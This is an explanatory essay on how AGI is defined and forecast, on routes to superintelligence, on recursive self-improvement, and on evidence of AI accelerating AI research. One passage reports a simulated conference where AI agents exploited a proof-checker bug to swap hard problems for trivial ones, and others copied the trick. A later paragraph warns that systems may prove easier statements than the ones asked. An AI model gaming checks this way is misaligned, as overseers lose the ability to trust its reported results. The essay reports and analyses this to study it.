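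Sutskever replied that broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but that the rate is hard to predict because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He did not say whether the pooled model would count as a superintelligence, which depends on the group it is compared with.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a human-level learner each spend two years learning a different occupation, and the developer combines the results without losing anything. The combined system then has 2,000 years of training. A person who retrained continuously for 50 years could learn only 25 of the occupations. But in each occupation, the system is only as good as a person with two years' training. Although it is far more versatile than any individual, a good veteran would outperform it in almost every field. Humanity as a whole already includes veterans of all 1,000 occupations.

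Breadth would still help with problems that span several fields. The system would have the skills of all 1,000 occupations, while very few people are both dentists and metallurgists. If a discovery needed only ordinary knowledge of both fields, the system might make it before any group of specialists did, because the right specialists might never meet.

To gain depth, the developer could put all 1,000 copies into the same occupation. Suppose someone with two years' experience gets 8 per cent of cases wrong, and each tenfold increase in experience halves the error rate. A veteran with 40 years' experience would get about 3.2 per cent wrong. The copies, with 2,000 years of pooled experience, far more than any human career allows, would get 1 per cent wrong.

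But some errors come from gaps in the whole profession's knowledge, which routine practice does not fill. If such gaps account for 3 of the original 8 percentage points, the veteran gets about 5 per cent wrong and the pooled copies 3.6 per cent. The copies are still better than any individual, but most of their remaining errors come from these gaps.

To conclude that the system would surpass humanity as a whole, Patel must therefore also assume that the pooled learner could discover things that well-organised groups of specialists could not. It might do this by combining fields, learning from far more cases, or having many copies work together. Being able to learn a job as well as a person does not guarantee any of these abilities. The distance from AGI to superintelligence could be short if superintelligence means surpassing the best individual in each field, and much longer if it means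 surpassing humanity's best coordinated effort.

### Four routes and what might block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The most familiar is scaling, which means more computing, larger models and more data. They estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. This combines annual growth by a factor of 1.5 in the computing a dollar buys, 2.5 in spending on hardware and 3 in algorithmic efficiency. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. Even if each copy were only human-level, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of them running at high speed would amount to superintelligence.

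Spending is the weakest part of this extrapolation. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 every year for ten years, it would increase about 9,500-fold, so an industry that started at $100 billion a year would end at about $950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. If spending stayed level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 3.4 million. Developers may also run out of high-quality text later this decade. They can replace some of it with simulations or with a model's own checked work, which is easiest when a program can check the results automatically. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

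Developers might instead find a new kind of AI. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods, which produce models with frozen parameters, are not enough even for AGI, and that continual learning is one of the things missing. They consider breakthroughs almost impossible to forecast. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on text containing the science known before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This is a harsh test, since no person could have done so either, and humanity needed more than two centuries. But if Lerchner is right, a superintelligence would have to form new concepts from observation and test them against the physical world, and its progress would depend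 on the speed of experiments.

AGI systems could also become superintelligent as a group. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations, and markets where AI agents trade services with each other. Today's AI groups gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, because their members are often the same model with different instructions.

Such groups can also go wrong together. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

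The remaining route is recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues include three kinds: better code and hardware designs, better data for later systems to learn from, and a better division of labour that frees resources for more specialists. Under this broad definition, Patel's pooled learner already improves itself through data, though nobody has changed its design. The loop could stall because new chips take time to make and large experiments take time to run. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better than the last, and the proof-checker bug shows what can happen without one.

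Governments or companies could deliberately slow progress on all four routes, perhaps after an accident or because of public opposition. Economic and military competition would put pressure on them not to.

### When improvement speeds up and when it fades

Recursive self-improvement accelerates only if researchers improve faster than research gets harder. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough hardware could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks.

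Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the better researchers win. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. In the simplest case, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing held fixed,

rate of improvement in A = c × Aᵉ,

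where c is a constant and e is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| e | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 48 months | 135 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
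| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 34 months |

When e is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls as the feedback weakens. When e equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When e is above 1, the rate rises. With e = 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for any growth that speeds up without more people or computers.

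The elasticity has two parts:

e = s + h × k.

Here s is the effect of existing discoveries on the rate of new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because the easier discoveries come first. The term k is the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, and h is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. If s is 0.4, k is 0.5 and h is 0.8, then e is 0.8 and progress fades, even though AI helps with the research at every stage. If h rises to 1.4, e becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates.

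Machines able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought they unquestionably would. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could fade even after AI took over all the research, if discoveries became harder more quickly than the AI improved.

The elasticity can also change along the way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to it can save at most another $500,000. Growth therefore speeds up only until the other process becomes the bottleneck.

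Better algorithms may also add nothing without more computing. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. More capable AI could bring in more revenue to pay for more computing, though this depends on customers, factories and power stations.

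The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, objects that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. For the last row of the table to continue, e would have to stay above 1 through every doubling, while growth in finite systems usually hits limits and levels off in an S-shaped curve. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but it doesn't show when growth would start to level off. If e fell from 1.5 to 0.5 after three doublings, algorithms would already have become eight times as efficient in a little over two years. A burst like this might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, or it might end well before that.

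A burst could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. The abilities that improve algorithms might accelerate alone, since a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a school has a better curriculum. A system that improved in this way would be superhuman at programming and mathematics but still fail DeepMind's standard. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although a narrow system might discover a much better method of learning that then helped in every field.

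### AI doing AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of its progress towards automated research, the R&D Automation Index, which rates work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, but is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

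These figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. A large share of work also doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed. If the 26 per cent of the work had taken 26 per cent of everyone's time, and Claude now did it instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

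The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR widens the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and finds that growth in computing does not explain it.

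In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's range includes values below and above two, so the findings are compatible. METR's estimate has important weaknesses. It relies on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the general improvement. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing the details could help other developers speed up.

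Even a true doubling would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because better tools could double the pace once without increasing it further. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already warned that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

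Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, use one of these surveys to estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

R × r × 6.5 > 1.

R is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. r is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute grows about 2.7 times. With these values, acceleration requires each point to add at least 15 per cent to research effort.

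To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when AI may not have helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. They consider even this too high, since the staff probably overestimated their gains. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but think it is getting stronger.

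This conclusion depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. The tripling comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. If we put ten into their formula and leave everything else unchanged, R is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent, below 9. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for ruling out acceleration now.

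The table shows which of the main figures come from the companies themselves. The eightfold rise in lines of code is the hardest to interpret, because the GitHub study found that lines of code grew far more than finished releases.

| Finding | Who produced it | Self-reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Anthropic | Yes |
| Staff say that Claude makes them four times as productive | Anthropic | Yes |
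| Engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time | Anthropic | Yes |
| The share of research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic develops AI 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | METR | No, but based on Anthropic's data |
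| One more index point adds about 9% to research effort | Cunningham and colleagues | No, but based on the staff survey |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in these tasks someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

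### Problems that specialists had left open

Mathematics provides better evidence of whether AI can do what a whole field has not. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, some better supported than others. OpenAI claims to have proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The list also includes a proposed proof, written in the formal language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

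The largest collection is OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. They came from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. If two specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, checking them all would take about 28 person-years.

Lean greatly reduces this work, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A system under pressure to succeed might prove an easier statement instead, much as the agents at the simulated conference did.

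If the main results hold up, AI will have solved problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. This would be strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, an ability that the pooled learner needs and that practice in 1,000 occupations would not guarantee. It would be weaker evidence that AI has surpassed mathematicians as a group. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems and publish the successes, while mathematicians may have neglected many of the same problems because they seemed unimportant. To judge the size of the advantage, mathematicians would need to know which problems the model attempted and how often it failed, and to rate the problems' importance before seeing the answers.

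Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean. A system that proposed 722 new drugs could be as far ahead of medical researchers as it was of mathematicians, and nobody would know until the trials were over.

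## How the choice of definition changes forecast dates

In October 2023, AI researchers forecast an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They did not expect an even chance of machines doing the same for every occupation until 2116. The two definitions are nearly the same, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, but the dates are 69 years apart. Depending on which date someone quotes, they can say that researchers expect AGI within a working lifetime or after most people now alive have died.

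### Every task and every occupation

Both forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were asked to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

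AI Impacts chose at random who received which question, and 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. So individual researchers did not contradict themselves, but two random samples of one profession should give similar answers to similar questions. If anything, FAOL should come first. If we treat an occupation as one complicated task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so for any year t

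P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The answers have gone the other way in all four surveys.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication. About 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. Over eight years, the HLMI forecast has fallen from 45 years ahead to 18, but the forecasts for the two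 questions are still several decades apart.

### Why the answers differ

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so respondents who expected a disaster might have given a later date for FAOL. But the chance of disaster they expected would have to be large to explain the gap. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), gives HLMI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2110 under the original method. To bring that down to 50 per cent, respondents would need to see about a 37 per cent chance of something that stops AI research for the rest of the century. In the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee also doubts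 that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the instruction to matter.

Respondents may instead have thought about adoption when they answered the FAOL question, since "automation of labor" sounds like people losing their jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording expressly excludes deployment. If RAND's fact-checkers missed this error, some hurried respondents probably made it too. Their answers would then mean that they expect employers to keep hiring people for more than 50 years to do jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply.

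The word "task" could also be responsible. Some people may take it to mean only mental work, or something narrow and well specified, while a job includes vague responsibilities that nobody has written down. The former employee thinks this kind of explanation is the most likely. The preceding questions may have encouraged these readings. The HLMI group first dated four items from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a real Taylor Swift one. The FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go, so they had just been thinking about the hardest cases. Physical work cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents gave AI researchers, who work mostly at computers, a later date than any of the 39 tasks.

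A commenter on the post argues that automating all work includes automating management and politics, which amounts to AI taking over, and that researchers who think of AI as a tool may push the date back to avoid that conclusion. But "every task" includes management and politics too, so this does not explain why only one group would do so.

Part of the gap comes from the statistics. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. The others gave their probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first format put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Because the second format stops at 50 years, any date after about 2073 from that group depends on the curve that AI Impacts fitted to the answers. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 30 per cent chance within 50 years. That answer fits both a constant yearly chance, which brings the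 total to 50 per cent after 97 years, and a yearly chance that rises steadily from zero, which does so after 70.

This makes 2116 a very rough number, but it can't explain away the gap. The forecasts also differ for a 10 per cent chance, with 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, and both years are well within the period that respondents considered.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as measures of the same thing and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Whether this is better than using one question alone depends on why the answers differ. The combined date is too late if respondents misread the FAOL question, and too early if they took "task" too narrowly. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the forecasts describe a coherent future. He points out that together they imply AI would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations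 before it could do every job.

The former employee suggests putting both questions to the same people. If the gap disappeared, the wording probably caused it. If it didn't, the respondents could explain which jobs they think would remain once a machine can do every task.

### Metaculus and the problem of fixed tests

Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores its members for accuracy, avoids words such as "task" by listing specific tests. It asks separately when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. For each question, a single system must pass all four tests and be integrated enough to do things like explain its answers.

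| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in text, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass for human over two hours of text, images and audio, with judges trying to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on questions about what an ambiguous word refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice test, and 90% on average |
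| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data | 90% at the first attempt on programming problems of job-interview difficulty |
| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

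In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weak version of AGI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stronger version (about 1,900). Both dates used to be much later. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for thresholds of this kind fell from 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even when the threshold includes robotics.

The model car is a more likely cause of the four-year gap between the medians than knowledge or programming, which probably contribute little because current models are strongest there. Building the car requires fine control of real parts. The longer conversation test may also add time, since companies train their products to say that they are AI, and someone would have to build one that pretends to be human. An AI that could run a research laboratory but had no hands would not count as the first general AI system,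 even though it would be far more important than one that could build the car.

Old tests can delay the weak version too. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, no longer runs, so someone has to organise an equivalent. The limit of ten SAT exams may be even harder to satisfy, because a modern model trains on so much of the internet that its data almost certainly includes more. Errors in the tests are another risk. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that always gave the right answer could not reach 75 per cent.

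Each added test can also make the forecast date later, because a definition is met only when the last test is passed. If each of four tests has an 80 per cent chance of being passed by 2030, and the chances are independent, the chance of passing all four by then is 41 per cent. It could be as high as 80 per cent if one general improvement would solve them all.

### Top professionals and a ladder of milestones

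The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports the forecasts that the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made using this definition between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of forecasting on many subjects) expects it in 2047.

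The assumption matters because experts gave only an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100. Their chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40 per cent. Without the assumption, the date for an even chance would be later.

The forecast date for this definition is 18 years later than the date for Metaculus's stronger one, even though only Metaculus's includes robotics. The requirement to assemble a model car therefore can't be the main reason forecasts generally differ. Metaculus requires success on four tests, while the institute's definition covers every office profession. A system that outperformed top lawyers, architects and translators would not meet the institute's definition if it were only an average actuary. The institute also selects its forecasters, while anyone can join Metaculus. Nobody has asked both groups both questions, so we cannot tell how much of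 the 18 years comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters.

The panel's question also depends on opinion, because it is about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result from this type of question after a critic objected. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say that a "rapid" scenario best described AI in 2030, which is different from a 23 per cent chance that the scenario will happen. A forecaster who was sure that exactly 23 per cent would choose "rapid" would give the same answer while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it.

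The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones instead of a single AGI date. The first is an automated coder that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Next comes a system that could replace all the company's researchers, and later one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional. The project compares AI with individuals at every milestone, so even its superintelligence may fall short of Google DeepMind's standard, which uses large, coordinated groups.

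A forecaster can expect the first milestone soon and still think the last is far away. The interval depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. But even the first milestone's forecast date depends on exactly what it requires. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If AI could do 16-hour tasks today and the doubling time were four months, it would reach 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, after 13 months, and 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work, after 28. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore disagree by more than a year about when the automated coder will arrive, if one thinks it needs to handle a month's work and the other a year's.

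AI Impacts has asked researchers how soon superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean HLMI and someone who uses it to mean superintelligence could therefore easily give forecast dates a decade apart.

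### The forecasts side by side

The table adds two forecasts with other definitions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll's definition requires the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some unlike those the system was originally trained on.

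| Definition | Comparison group | Does learning count? | Who was asked | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task | Human workers | No | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| | | | | December 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL: every occupation | Human workers | No | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| | | | | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Students and ordinary people | Partly: limited practice on a game and an exam | Website members | July 2026 | August 2028 |
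| Metaculus, first general AI system | Ordinary people; set scores | No | Website members | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| | | | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Alexander: 90% of knowledge jobs | People in those jobs | No | One blogger | Undated | 2034 |
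| Cybernews: wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-trained person | Partly: tasks outside original training | AI researchers | October 2026 | Three to five years ahead |

In the Cybernews survey, about 22 per cent of respondents said AGI already exists and 24 per cent expected it within two years, for a combined 47 per cent after rounding. Another 19 per cent chose three to five years, so the median falls in that range. The survey had a small sample and used a loose definition of AGI.

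Any comparison between rows has to take into account who answered and when. The AI Impacts respondents answered before the release of many of the systems that Metaculus members had seen by July 2026, and the LEAP experts are not a random sample of AI researchers. The most useful comparisons are between rows with the same respondents, such as the FAOL and HLMI rows from the same year. In the Cybernews poll, the share who thought the system already existed fell from 22.3 to 5.9 per cent when the definition changed from the level of a well-trained person to far beyond the best experts.

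### Disagreement that remains

People who use the same definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Cybernews respondents all had the same definition of AGI, but 22.3 per cent said it existed and 3.9 per cent said nobody could ever build it.

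Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic staff and American adults about a specific achievement, a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Of the staff, 91 per cent expect AI to be able to make one by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The staff could be better informed because they know more about the systems. They could also be more biased, because they chose to work at an AI company and may benefit from its success.

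Forecasters with no company interests to defend also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will soon be that good at research, which neither group can settle by changing its definitions.

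Some forecasters also trust trends more, while others give more weight to how rarely the world changes very quickly. Alexander expects present trends to bring AGI near the early end of his range, but he gives a 25% probability to dates after 2045, partly because he may be wrong about everything. Someone else could agree with all his evidence and give those later dates 50%.

### One forecaster, four dates

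To isolate the effect of the definition, imagine a forecaster at the end of 2026 whose view of progress stays fixed. She believes that the best system can do 60 per cent of the tasks in remote work, and that the share it can't do halves every two years. She thinks it needs 32 times as much practice as a typical recruit to learn an unfamiliar job, and that this number halves every 18 months. On open research problems, she expects the system to match 20 coordinated experts now, and that number to double every year. She also assumes that employers take ten years to hand over half of remote work once a system can do 90 per cent of it. Ten years is also Alexander's median for the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

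| Standard | Requirement | How she gets there | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Can do 90% of remote work | 40% undone falls to 10% in two halvings | End of 2030 |
| Learning | Learns a new job with no more practice than a recruit | 32 falls to 1 in five halvings | Mid-2034 |
| All humanity | Outperforms 20,000 coordinated experts, as a stand-in for humanity's best effort | 20 rises to 20,480 in ten doublings | End of 2036 |
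| Economic | Actually does half of remote work | Ten years after the task standard | End of 2040 |

Her dates for "AGI" and related terms span ten years, though she has never changed her mind. Defining transformative AI by economic growth could give an even later date, since half of remote work is much less than half of the economy.

The order in which the standards are met can also change. If employers needed only three years, the economic standard would be met at the end of 2033, before the learning standard. If they waited for a system that could learn a job the way a new recruit does and then took three years, it would be met in mid-2037. Her economic date therefore depends heavily on whether firms adopt AI as a tool or hire it as a worker.

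Definitions can also hide disagreement. Suppose a second forecaster thinks the share of undone tasks halves only every four years, and so expects 90 per cent by the end of 2034. If he means the task standard by AGI and the first forecaster means the learning standard, both will say "2034" and believe they agree, although she expects his milestone four years earlier than he does.

### Writing a forecast about learning

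A few of the 39 tasks in the AI Impacts survey measure learning directly, such as beating human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' play, and beating people at Go after playing only as many games as they have. But the well-known AGI questions measure learning only slightly or not at all, mostly for practical reasons. A threshold such as "90 per cent on this exam" is easy to state, and anyone can check the result. A learning test needs tasks the system has never seen, but a question published today may not resolve for ten years, and developers can train on anything it mentions in the meantime. Limiting the training data, as Metaculus does by allowing only ten exams, doesn't help much if outsiders can't inspect the data. Progress on one type of new task can also be misleading, as the rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

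A better question would fix the procedure and leave the tasks unknown, such as "In which year will a commercially available AI system first learn at least 15 of 20 unfamiliar office jobs as quickly as a typical recruit?" The rules would have to settle the details that usually cause arguments later.

- **Jobs.** Each year an independent panel invents 200 jobs, such as handling claims under the rules of a fictional insurer, and draws 20 by lot on the day of the test. It discloses them only afterwards and never uses them again.
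- **Human baseline.** Thirty recruits learn each job from the same manuals and supervisors. The panel records how many hours the median recruit needs to reach a stated standard of work.
- **System.** Its developer submits it before the draw and may not change it afterwards. The system can keep notes or adjust its own parameters, because the question concerns what it learns, whatever the method.
- **Pass.** The system must reach the standard in each job with no more cases and no more help from supervisors than the median recruit, and repeat it four weeks later without new instruction.
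- **Missing tests.** Forecasters give a separate probability for each year, on the condition that the panel holds the test. If it does not, the forecast for that year is void.

The pass mark of 15 would separate weak learners from strong ones fairly well. A system that could learn half of all such jobs would pass by luck about 2 per cent of the time, while one that could learn 90 per cent would pass about 99 per cent of the time. A system that could learn three-quarters would pass about 62 per cent of the time, so results near the pass mark would need a second test. Testing several systems each year would also make a lucky pass more likely, but a compulsory retest would reduce that risk.

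The test has to count cases as well as hours, because software could read a million practice claims in an afternoon. The retest after four weeks identifies systems that learn well but retain nothing.

If each recruit needs 100 hours to learn a job and earns $25 an hour, the test's 600 recruits would cost $1.5 million a year in wages, not counting supervisors' pay. A forecasting site could not easily afford this, but a government or a large foundation could. They could save money by using five jobs in most years and all 20 only when a system did well.

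Forecasters could also date several levels of learning ability instead of one. They might give separate years for a system that needs ten times as much practice as a recruit, three times as much, and the same amount. Unlike a single AGI date, these dates would show whether forecasters expect learning to improve steadily or in a sudden jump. Forecasters could also check the first date long before the last level is reached, and anyone who got it badly wrong would have a reason to revise the last one.

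## Claims that AGI has arrived, and what depends on them

A forecast of AGI is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI already existed, and many replies were about what they meant by the term. Until April of that year, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived could also have changed who received billions of dollars.

### A billion-dollar company

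In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value within the next five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. His example, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

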